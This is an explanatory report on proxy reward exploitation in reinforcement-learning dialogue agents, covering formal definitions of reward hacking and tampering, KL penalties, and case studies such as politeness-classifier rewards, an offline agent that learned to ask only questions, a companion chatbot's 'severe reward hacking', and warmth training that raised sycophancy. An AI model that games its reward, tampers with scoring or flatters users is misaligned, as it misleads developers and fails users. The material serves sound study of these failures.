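# Proxy reward exploitation in reinforcement learning for dialogue agents

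## How are dialogue agents trained by reward, and what is proxy exploitation?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a customer-service chatbot, a voice assistant or a companion app. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network that builds text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Developers first train the model to imitate existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely.

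Developers want dialogue agents to do things like solve a user's problem or offer comfort on a bad day, but success at these is hard to compute. They therefore train the agents on a proxy reward, a quickly computed score that stands in for the intended quality. Proxy exploitation occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. Researchers also use the terms reward hacking, reward gaming and overoptimization, though these do not all mean exactly the same thing.

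### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random. At each step, the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state), sets the switch (the action) and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, the rule that links temperatures to switch settings (the policy) shifts toward settings that earn more reward.

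For a dialogue agent, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a reply. The policy is a probability for every possible reply, given that conversation. One pass through the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent receives the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message.
2. It draws a reply at random according to its policy, so repeated draws give different replies.
3. The scoring procedure returns a number for the reply.
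4. The algorithm changes the model's internal parameters a little, so that replies with better-than-usual scores become more probable and the others less.

Judging whether a reply is better than usual requires a baseline. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average score of several replies to the same message. Suppose four replies score 1, 1, 2 and 4. The average is 2, so the update makes the reply that scored 4 more likely, makes the two that scored 1 less likely, and leaves the one that scored 2 roughly unchanged. The update depends only on the scores, not on the reasons for them, so whatever the high-scoring replies have in common becomes more frequent, whether that is a correct answer or a cheerful opening.

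A dialogue agent's initial policy is that of the starting model, the language model before reinforcement learning. This model already writes fluent replies, whereas the thermostat begins by acting at random.

### One score per reply, or one per conversation

In the standard setup that Lambert describes, each training episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the agent's reply has no influence on what the user writes next. Credit is easy to assign because there is only one reply to reward, but the score cannot reflect the reply's later consequences, such as a customer coming back angry two messages later.

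Training on whole conversations brings the consequences in. It also requires someone to play the user, either a real person or a simulated user, meaning a program or model that fills the human side. Each reply then receives credit for its own reward plus the rewards that follow, often with later ones discounted:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at turn t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If the conversation is scored only at the end, every term but the last is zero. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a study of conversational training, describes a simple way to handle this case. The algorithm compares the final score with those of other conversations and gives the resulting credit to every earlier turn and every word piece within it. However, *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, points out that a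 single final score does not show which turns helped and which hurt.

In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that information in emotional-support conversations. An AI judge, a language model prompted to score, tracked a simulated user's unmet needs as a distance from a fully supported state. They rewarded each reply for the change in distance, so if the distance goes from 10 to 6 and then to 7, the two replies earn +4 and −1. Rewarding the remaining distance would have given a poor reply late in a good conversation a high score because of earlier turns. Training on a combination of each turn's own reward and the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, a test of emotional support. GRPO with one score per conversation reached 73.6. However, EMPA also supplied the environment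 and the form of the reward used in training. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the same model improved only from 74.0 to 75.7.

How an agent can exploit its reward depends partly on when the score is given. Scoring each reply rewards a polite phrase immediately, whether or not the problem is ever solved. A score for the whole conversation can reflect the unsolved problem, but when a conversation goes well, it also credits filler along with the turn that solved the problem.

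### Where the number comes from

Developers of dialogue agents have drawn rewards from six main sources:

- Hand-written rules compute a score directly from the text, for instance by counting question marks.
- Classifiers sort text into categories; a politeness classifier estimates how likely a reply is to be polite.
- Reward models predict how good a reply is, on the basis of past human judgments or reactions.
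- User reactions come from the people in the conversation, as a heart emoji or a thumbs-up.
- Task success records whether something checkable happened, such as a completed booking.
- AI judges grade single replies or whole conversations according to a written prompt.

All of these rewards reduce something complex to a single number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression and attributes exploitation partly to it, because replies that differ greatly in quality can receive the same score and the worse reply is often easier to produce.

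The problem is worst when the conversation has no definite task. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) wrote that an objective is easy to state for a system that carries out a task: do what the user asked in as few turns as possible. They considered a proper objective difficult to specify for an agent meant to engage people in general conversation. They warned that a badly specified reward could be "catastrophic", especially in agents that learn live from their users, and added that the evaluation of dialogue was itself unsolved. Developers therefore had no dependable way to notice a bad reward. The systems of 2017 were small networks, far weaker than today's, but the difficulty remains. *EIBench* still separates mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, from subjective tasks, where recent work often uses AI judges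 because there is no fast check.

### The missing parcel

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual informal definition of proxy exploitation: the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down or stays the same. Theorists use "true reward" to mean the intended quality expressed as a number.

A customer writes that a parcel due on Monday has not arrived. One possible reply is "I traced your parcel. It is at the Leeds depot and will reach you tomorrow. Sorry for the delay." Another is "Thanks for your message. We are so sorry. Please be patient, and kindly check back later." If the proxy reward counts the words "thanks", "sorry", "please" and "kindly", the tracing reply scores 1 and the courteous reply scores 4. A careful person scoring usefulness, with 1 for a reply that includes the parcel's location and 0 for one that does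 not, would give the tracing reply 1 and the courteous reply 0.

Polite words are a surface feature here, a property of wording that the agent can add without changing what the reply achieves. Training on the count shifts probability from the tracing reply to the courteous one, and the averages move in opposite directions:

| Share of courteous replies | Average polite words | Average usefulness |
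|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 0.1 |

A developer who watched only the middle column would see steady progress.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this pattern into a formal condition. Write J₁(π) for the average total proxy reward that a policy π collects, and J₂(π) for its average total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there exist two policies, π and π′, such that

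J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The condition is that π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the intended quality. Let π always send the tracing reply and π′ always send the courteous one. Then 1 < 4 on the proxy and 1 > 0 on the intended quality, so the condition holds. Any two rows of the table also satisfy it.

The formal condition is narrower than the informal definition in one respect. If usefulness stays exactly level while the count rises, Pang and colleagues would call it gaming, but the second inequality does not hold. This report counts such a case as exploitation, because the training has produced nothing that anyone wanted.

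### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards unhackable if no pair of policies satisfies the condition, so that improving the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. They found that this is rare. When the policies include every possible way of choosing at random among actions, two rewards are unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or if one gives all policies the same value, which makes it useless for training.

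The second exception is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the delivery company also cares about tone and marks replies out of ten: eight points for locating the parcel, plus half a point per polite word up to a maximum of two. Consider three replies:

| Reply | Polite words | Quality out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Traces the parcel, four polite words | 4 | 10 |
| Traces the parcel, one polite word | 1 | 8.5 |
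| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 |

The count ranks these replies correctly, so an agent that had to send the same reply every time could safely train on it. But a policy can also choose between the best reply and the bare refusal by coin toss. It then averages 2 polite words and 5 points, whereas a policy that always sends the one-polite-word reply averages 1 polite word and 8.5 points. The coin toss scores higher on the count, even though the company would prefer the other policy. To be safe, a proxy must therefore get the relative sizes of the gaps between replies right as well as their order. In effect it has to be a rescaled copy of the true reward, which developers could use directly if they were able to write it down.

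Skalse and colleagues looked for safe proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They showed that none exist even if the agent is restricted to policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. Such a proxy does exist if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. If it counts only the attic, it is unsafe, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The finite-list guarantee does not cover language models, because training adjusts their probabilities over a continuous range.

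Training on a hackable proxy does not always go wrong. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Many reversals are also harmless in practice. For example, an excellent policy may score badly on the proxy, but training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against exploitation, but experiments are needed to measure how often exploitation occurs and how severe it is.

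Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what practitioners mean. They argued that earlier work did not separate a reasonable proxy from a reward that was never related to the goal, and that it set no level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. To address both problems, they used a reference policy, for which the starting model is the natural choice in dialogue. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior. Hacking occurs if the policy trained on that proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy did.

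By this test, the count of polite words in the two-reply version of the parcel case is not a proxy, because more polite words always go with less help. Suppose instead that, as in ordinary customer service, the starting model sends a reply that is both helpful and polite 60 percent of the time, a bare refusal 30 percent of the time and the empty courteous reply 10 percent of the time. Polite words and usefulness now correlate at about 0.8, so the count looks like a sensible proxy. Yet an agent that sent only the empty courteous reply would average 4 polite words per reply, the highest average possible with these three replies, while usefulness fell from 0.6 to 0. The correlation depended on the starting mix of replies, which training was free to change.

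### Tampering, incompetence and style

Tampering with the reward mechanism is one of three things that can resemble proxy exploitation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and they explicitly exclude gaming a reward function. A delivery agent that edited the list of polite words or overwrote its own logged score would be tampering. One that writes "kindly" in every sentence is exploiting the proxy, because it leaves the mechanism intact. Skalse and colleagues, however, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and Pang and colleagues avoid the word "hacking" for that reason. The distinction is less clear when the reward comes from people. Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional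 state to collect more likes, and they would class that as tampering because the user is part of the reward process.

In principle, ordinary incompetence is easier to distinguish from exploitation. An agent that cannot read the tracking database and gives a curt, wrong answer does badly on both the proxy and actual quality, whereas exploitation raises the proxy score without improving quality. A single transcript seldom shows which has occurred, since an empty, courteous reply may come from an exploited word count or from a model that could never trace parcels. Developers therefore need both measures from before and after training. A flawed reward function can also produce behavior that looks like a broken model. Pang and colleagues recall a negotiating agent from 2017 that ended up producing incomprehensible sentences, which they attribute to a reward function that did not cover such sentences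 and so did nothing to discourage them.

Exploitation is hardest to tell from improvement when the change in style is wanted, because politeness, for example, can be part of what makes a reply good. Lambert objects to the view that training on human preferences is "just style transfer", and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself and has value to readers. He points to Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer in training and which rose ten places on Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers. He thinks the extra length helped the raters. But he also describes many models from that period that exploited automatic chat tests, scoring higher by giving longer answers without becoming more useful, which led the makers of some tests to add a correction for length.

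Proxy exploitation differs from useful learning in its effect on intended quality. On the delivery company's ten-point scale, the first four polite words in a reply earn half a point each, so an agent that learns to include them is doing what the company wanted. A fifth polite word raises the count without improving quality, and quality falls if the agent drops the tracing information to make room for more courtesies. This test depends on how well quality is judged. Lambert notes that long answers can feel more thorough to people who are evaluating quickly, so a hasty human rating is itself a proxy.

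### Distance from the starting model

Training with reward usually also includes a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one draws replies from the trained policy, divides each reply's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows when the policy often produces replies that the starting model would rarely have written.

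Developers multiply the divergence by a chosen weight and subtract the result, called the KL penalty, from the reward. A large weight keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it change more to increase reward. In the two-reply parcel case, an agent that goes from 10 percent courteous replies to 90 percent has a divergence of about 1.76, using natural logarithms. An agent that changes in the opposite direction, from 90 percent empty courtesies to 90 percent traced parcels, has the same divergence and receives the same penalty.

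## What happens when politeness is the reward?

The parcel example is fictional, but in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained a real dialogue agent on a similar reward. The reward was the score a politeness classifier gave each reply. The agent became more polite, and human raters judged its conversation to be about as good as before. A comparison system that only picked from ten stock sentences scored far higher on the classifier, but its conversation was worse.

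Politeness is a sensible goal for an agent. *Can You be More Social?* (2020), a study of customer service for newly recruited drivers, found that polite and positive messages made drivers more likely to complete the process and make a first trip. The study looked at messages that service staff ordinarily write, so its result may not hold when an algorithm searches for whatever wording scores highest.

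### The classifier

The classifier learned from requests that Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, made to one another. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected over 10,000 of these requests for *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. Each request had two sentences, the second ending in a question mark. For each one, five paid raters imagined that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

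The classifier was trained only on the politest quarter and the least polite quarter of the requests. Labels for the middle half would have been unreliable, because all five raters agreed on which side of neutral a request fell only 3 to 8 percent of the time. The omission matters when the classifier is used as a reward, because much of ordinary conversation is neither polite nor rude, and the training data had no examples of that kind.

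Niu and Bansal tested their classifier, a small neural network, by training it only on Wikipedia requests. It correctly classified 85.0 percent of other Wikipedia requests and 70.2 percent of Stack Exchange requests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had new people rate the same requests, their ratings matched the original labels 86.7 percent of the time for Wikipedia and 80.9 percent for Stack Exchange. The classifier was therefore close to human accuracy on Wikipedia but about 11 points below it on Stack Exchange. Niu and Bansal then retrained it on both sites and used it to score film dialogue, which differs from both. They published sample scores for film lines but no accuracy figure.

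### Combining imitation with reward

The agent was also a small network, far weaker than current language models. It read two lines of a film conversation and wrote the third. Its training material was 245,000 such exchanges from film scripts, after a first round on 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles. Training minimized a combined loss:

L = L_ML + β·L_RL, with β = 2.

The first term, L_ML, is for imitation. It falls as the agent assigns more probability to the line that actually comes next in the script. For the second term, the agent samples a reply of its own and the classifier returns R, its estimate of the probability that the reply is polite:

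L_RL = −(R − R_b) · log p(sampled reply).

Here R_b is the baseline, which Niu and Bansal fixed at 0.5.

These settings limit the reward's influence. A sampled reply has a weight of 2 × (R − 0.5), which cannot exceed 1, and the scripted line always has a weight of 1. Even a perfectly polite sampled reply therefore counts no more in training than the scripted line. Film dialogue is not especially polite, and a network that only imitated it averaged 0.49 on the classifier.

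Niu and Bansal took their combined loss, which has a reward term and an imitation term, from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017). That earlier paper, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, also tested the reward without the imitation term. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. On news articles, training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L from 35.5 to 39.1, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of ten, and many of the summaries ended in fragments. With both terms, ROUGE-L rose only to 36.9, but readability was 7.04. Niu and Bansal did not report an agent trained on politeness alone, so their study does not show how much imitation contributed to their agent's good conversation.

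### Ten stock sentences

For the main evaluation, Niu and Bansal drew 300 conversations from their data. Two people rated each system's reply from 1 to 5 for politeness, and again for quality, meaning relevance and coherence. There were six systems:

| System | Classifier score (0 to 1) | Rated politeness | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, imitation only | 0.49 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Agent trained with the politeness reward | 0.61 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
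| Fusion | 0.61 | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Label | 0.72 | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Retrieval | 0.88 | 3.57 | 3.15 |
| Generic-10 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 2.99 |

Only the second system learned from a reward. Fusion averages the base model's word probabilities with those of a model trained on polite lines, which doesn't use the conversation as input. Label learns from scripted lines tagged with their politeness scores, and users then request a high score. Retrieval copies a polite line from the training scripts that shares words with the conversation. Generic-10 does the same but chooses from only ten sentences, including "thanks.", "no problem." and "can you clarify?". Niu and Bansal picked the ten by hand from the most frequent sentences in the polite requests.

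The trained agent was significantly politer than the base model. Its quality score was 0.12 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so quality is best read as unchanged. Generic-10 had the highest classifier score and the lowest quality, significantly below both the base model and the trained agent. Generic-10 and the trained agent together meet the formal condition for a hackable reward, since Generic-10 scored higher on the proxy and the trained agent scored higher on quality.

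Fusion had the same classifier score as the trained agent, but its rated quality was half a point lower. A developer who watched only the classifier would have thought the two equally good. The classifier measured politeness fairly well, as its average scores for the six systems correlated with rated politeness at 0.83. The same averages correlated with rated quality at about −0.62, although six systems are too few to establish a trend. The quality ratings are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two raters was 0.35 for quality and 0.46 for politeness.

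In one sample exchange, a character asks another, with several insults, whether they are a liar. Generic-10 replies "no problem." and the trained agent replies "you're hurting me!" The trained agent has its own recurring problems, however. For example, after a line describing how a man's lips stretched into a smile, it replies "your lips are so beautiful", which, as Niu and Bansal point out, compliments the wrong person.

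### Fixed and moving baselines

If stock phrases score 0.93, one might expect a trained agent to end up using them. Niu and Bansal touch on this in a footnote about the baseline. They also tried a "self-critical" baseline, which is the score of the reply the agent builds by taking the most probable word at every step. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced this baseline for agents that describe pictures.

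Suppose the agent samples a reply that scores 0.8. Against the fixed baseline of 0.5, its weight is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the reply becomes more likely. The self-critical version instead uses the score of the agent's best guess as the baseline. If that score is 0.85, the weight is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05, and the same polite reply becomes less likely. This baseline rises each time the best guess gets politer, so the algorithm reinforces only replies that are even politer. Niu and Bansal speculate that the agent usually ends up with a few very generic and very polite replies. They found that the fixed baseline gave better responses, but published no ratings of the self-critical version.

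The speculation is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation. Rennie and colleagues prove that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled reply. Subtracting the same number from every score changes every reply's weight equally, and because the replies' probabilities must sum to 1, the effects of these changes cancel out on average. Both baselines therefore favor the politest reply in the long run. With the fixed baseline, a reply that scores 0.95 has a weight of +0.45, so over many samples it still becomes more likely relative to the one that scores 0.8.

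They can still differ in how training gets there. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, gave an algorithm three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0 and started it with a strong preference for the worthless one. They compared a low and a high baseline that made the updates equally noisy. With the low baseline, most of what the algorithm tried got a positive weight, so it quickly committed to options it had already tried, and some runs ended on the 0.7 option. The high baseline reduced the probability of mediocre options, so the algorithm kept exploring, and all 15 runs reached the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise concludes that a baseline equal to the expected reward helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, rather than less noisy.

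In these small problems, the agent succeeds by finding the option with the highest reward. When the reward is a politeness classifier, that option may be "thanks." A fixed baseline of 0.5 is low for an agent whose replies mostly score above it, and it may have protected quality by slowing the agent's progress toward the highest score. That would fit Niu and Bansal's footnote, but the experiments with three options are much simpler than dialogue.

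Moving baselines have since become common, including GRPO's group average. If four replies score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the first falls below the average of 0.875, so training lowers its probability, however courteous it is. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a similar comparison with a coarser reward. A simulated user's predicted emotion after each candidate reply counts as +1, 0 or −1, and the algorithm normalizes these values across replies to the same context. When every candidate earns +1, none has an advantage, so the reward does not favor the most effusive one. If the reward were a classifier's continuous probability, small differences in score would still give some of these replies an advantage over others.

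### What a politeness score misses

Counting polite words is a poor measure even of politeness. In a study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, Wikipedia requests had an average politeness score of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Requests with "please" in mid-sentence, as in "Could you please say more", averaged +0.49. Those that began with "please" averaged −0.30, probably because the word then tends to introduce an order. Requests with "could" or "would" averaged +0.47, while those with "can" or "will" averaged only +0.09. The empty reply in the parcel example contains "Please be patient", which raises its score under the word count even though many readers would take it as an instruction.

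Niu and Bansal chose a neural classifier because it can learn such patterns, but it still made odd mistakes on film dialogue. "They were in a car accident" scored 0.10, and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" scored 0.03. If the agent had sampled the line about the accident during training, the line's weight would have been 2 × (0.10 − 0.5) = −0.8, which would have strongly discouraged a plain statement of fact.

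The larger problem, which more accurate scoring would not have solved, is that the classifier scored each reply without the conversation. "No problem." gets the same score after an apology as after an insult. Niu and Bansal observe that some questions leave little room for courtesy; someone who asks for a name, for example, wants the name without a humble preamble. The phrases that classifiers learn to recognize also tend to fit almost anywhere. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), which describes the predecessor of their classifier, one group of the network's units responds to gratitude, such as "thanks for help!" In the 2013 ratings, gratitude was the politest of the 20 strategies, at +0.87.

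Later scorers have the same weakness. *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data* (Bothe, 2021) applied a newer politeness model to about 103,000 lines of everyday conversation. The model scores each line from 1 to 5, with neutral around 3, and its scores correlate with human judgments at 0.66. It gave "Thank you, thank you, thanks again." 4.62 and "You may check out books or videos." 3.34. Both scores are reasonable, since repeated thanks are polite and a suggestion about books is neutral. But an agent trained on this scorer would gain 1.28 points by replacing the suggestion with the thanks.

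Developers can now write the rule about "please" into a prompt. A prompt in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) tells a language model to score a request as more polite when "please" softens it, especially mid-sentence, and as less polite when "please" opens a command. The prompt also lists greetings, gratitude and apologies as signs of politeness, and it tells the model to judge only how the request would sound to the recipient. A reward based on this prompt would score "please" correctly but would not measure whether a reply was useful.

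### Rewarding tone since 2025

More recent experiments reward broader qualities of tone, such as warmth or sounding human. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters, partly using a model that judged whether a reply came from a person or a machine. One version of this judge saw only the reply, and another also saw the conversation. On ordinary test replies, their accuracy was similar, at 90.8 and 89.5 percent respectively. On strange replies that had fooled general-purpose AI judges in earlier training, the judge without context detected 90.6 percent and the judge with context only 31.3 percent.

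A developer going by those figures would choose the judge that lacked context. But training with that judge led to what Zhang and colleagues call "severe reward hacking", in which the chatbot's sentences sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. They found only the context-aware judge usable. This is the clearest recent parallel to Generic-10, and here the agent did find the exploit through training.

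A judge that sees the conversation may still score replies poorly if its priorities stay fixed. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and later practical guidance. A scoring guide that always favors comfort would work at first, but it would still reward reassurance when the user needs practical guidance.

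A warmer tone can also cause problems when no reward is involved. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers had replies rewritten in a caring style, with instructions to preserve every factual detail, and trained models to imitate them. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. A reward for warmth could therefore lower accuracy even if the score measured warmth perfectly. The result itself is not proxy exploitation, because the training had no score to exploit.

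Politeness may not be the easiest feature to exploit in reward models trained on human preferences. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping samples of each of two preference datasets, then compared how it judged pairs of replies it had and had not seen. They measured 84 features of each reply, including four for politeness. They highlight two simple cues, length and compliance with the user's request, as overgeneralized. Polite phrases can still spread when the reward does not explicitly include them, as in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) also reports excessive politeness in a model trained with an AI judge as its reward.

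One way to limit such effects is to restrict what the algorithm can change. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, placed a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. They used three rewards, which were a high user rating, a conversation of at least two turns, and a conversation that closed with a farewell or thanks, loosely a measure of courtesy. The algorithm could choose only among six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. The three rewards led it to prefer different settings, so the choice of proxy still shaped the robot's behavior. But the algorithm could not learn to scatter thanks through the robot's replies, because it did not control the words.

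## What happens when questions, cheerfulness and laughter are rewarded?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers rewarded dialogue agents for conversational habits beyond politeness, such as asking questions, sounding cheerful and making the user laugh. One agent learned to do little but ask questions. A more restrained training method prevented that and drew slightly warmer reactions from users, but people still rated the trained agents below the original model. All of these agents, like Niu and Bansal's, were small networks.

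### Hand-written rewards for a good conversation

In 2016, agents that only imitated film subtitles answered almost anything with "I don't know", and two of them talking together soon got stuck repeating "See you later." To cure this, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of an agent talk to each other for up to five turns and scored every reply with a weighted sum:

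r = 0.25·r₁ + 0.25·r₂ + 0.5·r₃

- r₁ measures ease of answering. A separate imitation model estimates how likely the reply is to be met with one of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". The less likely they are, the higher r₁ is.
- r₂ measures new information. It equals −log cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are numerical summaries of the agent's last two turns. If the turns mean the same, the cosine is 1 and r₂ is 0.
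- r₃ measures coherence, meaning how well the reply and the preceding turns predict each other.

Judges compared the agent with a system that chose replies for coherence alone. They found little difference between single replies, preferring the agent's in 40 percent of comparisons and the other system's in 36 percent. They found the agent's replies easier to answer (52 against 23 percent) and strongly preferred its five-turn conversations (72 against 12 percent). By these measures the rewards worked, although in those conversations the agent was talking to a copy of itself, as in training, rather than to a person.

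Some of the agent's habits did satisfy the reward as written without necessarily serving its purpose. The agent tended to end its turn with a question, and when asked its age it replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?" A question is easy to answer even if it doesn't advance the conversation. Because r₂ compares only an agent's consecutive turns, it also failed to detect longer loops. In one, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the reward would come from people.

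### Learning from stored conversations

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put more than 40 dialogue models online, let people chat with them, and trained new agents on the stored conversations. This method is called offline reinforcement learning because the agent cannot try out its own replies while it learns. The team chose it so they could test an agent before releasing it to the public.

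They ran the experiment twice. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used 14,232 exchanges and 90 raters. The 2020 follow-up, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 45,179 exchanges, after the team had removed profanity and invalid messages, and 80 raters. Its reward had eight parts:

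| What earns reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent asks a question | 0.10 |
| The agent sounds positive | 0.10 |
| The agent avoids repeating words within a reply | 0.15 |
| The agent avoids repeating words across the conversation | 0.15 |
| The user sounds positive | 0.10 |
| The user laughs | 0.10 |
| The reply shares words with the user's message | 0.15 |
| The reply is close in meaning to the user's message | 0.15 |

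The question reward gave 0.5 for a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 for a question mark. "I know how you feel" therefore earns half the reward without being a question, and "where what?" earns all of it. The reward for positive tone used a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would accompany a message. The laughter reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol".

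The researchers had started with 30 candidate rewards and compared each one's scores on replies that users had voted up or down. Conversation length, for example, was no higher for upvoted replies, so they dropped it. This is a sensible check, but it covers only replies that the earlier models wrote. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues implies that training can break the correlation between a reward and users' votes.

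### An agent that asked only questions

The team first tried ordinary Q-learning. The agent builds its reply one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from adding word a to the conversation so far, s. Training moves each estimate toward

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation with the new word added, and γ = 0.5 discounts the future. The maximum runs over all possible next words, which favors errors on the high side. Suppose three next words are each worth 1, but the network estimates 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7. The maximum is 1.7, and the error then spreads to the estimates for earlier words. An agent that could try the overrated word would discover the mistake, but an offline agent never does.

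The resulting agent asked a question in every turn, and every reply reached the 30-token limit (a token is a word or piece of one). One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" When a user thanked it, the agent repeated an earlier opening, "where did you get??" Jaques and colleagues had described the question reward as easily exploitable, since the agent can earn it without cooperation from the user. They still gave it the largest weight of the seven rewards in their 2019 experiment, 0.157.

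Exploitation explains the constant questions but perhaps not the garbled wording, because the question reward doesn't favor nonsense over a well-formed question. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the same transcript to illustrate both exploitation and the problem of overestimating the value of words that rarely appear in the stored data.

### Two restraints on the agent

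The team's main remedy was KL-control, which builds a KL penalty into the objective:

L(q) = E_q[r(τ)]/c − D_KL(q‖p).

Here τ is a sequence of words, q is the trained policy's distribution over such sequences, p is the starting model's, and c = 2 halves the weight of the reward. For each word, this amounts to adding log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) to the scaled reward, where π is the policy. The first term favors words the starting model is likely to use, and the second favors variety.

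Their other remedy was a pessimistic estimate of future reward:

Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1, …, 5 of Q(s′, a′; dᵢ).

The researchers ran the network five times, each time with a different random part switched off (dᵢ), and kept the lowest estimate. The five estimates are similar for words the data covers well but vary more for unfamiliar words, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate more for those words.

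They tested two versions of KL-control. One kept the maximum from Q-learning. The other, Ψ-learning, replaced it with a smooth sum over all possible next words, which they expected to reduce overestimation.

### Warmer reactions and lower ratings

Raters chatted with each agent for at least six turns, then scored its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 5 to 35. Each agent received 40 sets of ratings. Upvotes and user reactions (a combination of signals such as positive mood and laughter) are given in standard deviations from the average.

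| Agent | Total rating | Diversity | Upvotes | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, pessimistic estimate | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| KL-control, Q-learning | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The pessimistic estimate helped little by itself, while KL-control recovered about half of the rating that plain Q-learning had lost. Both KL-control agents drew more positive reactions than the starting model, yet people rated them about four to five points lower. The 95 percent margins of error were under two points for every agent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Users also gave the starting model the most upvotes.

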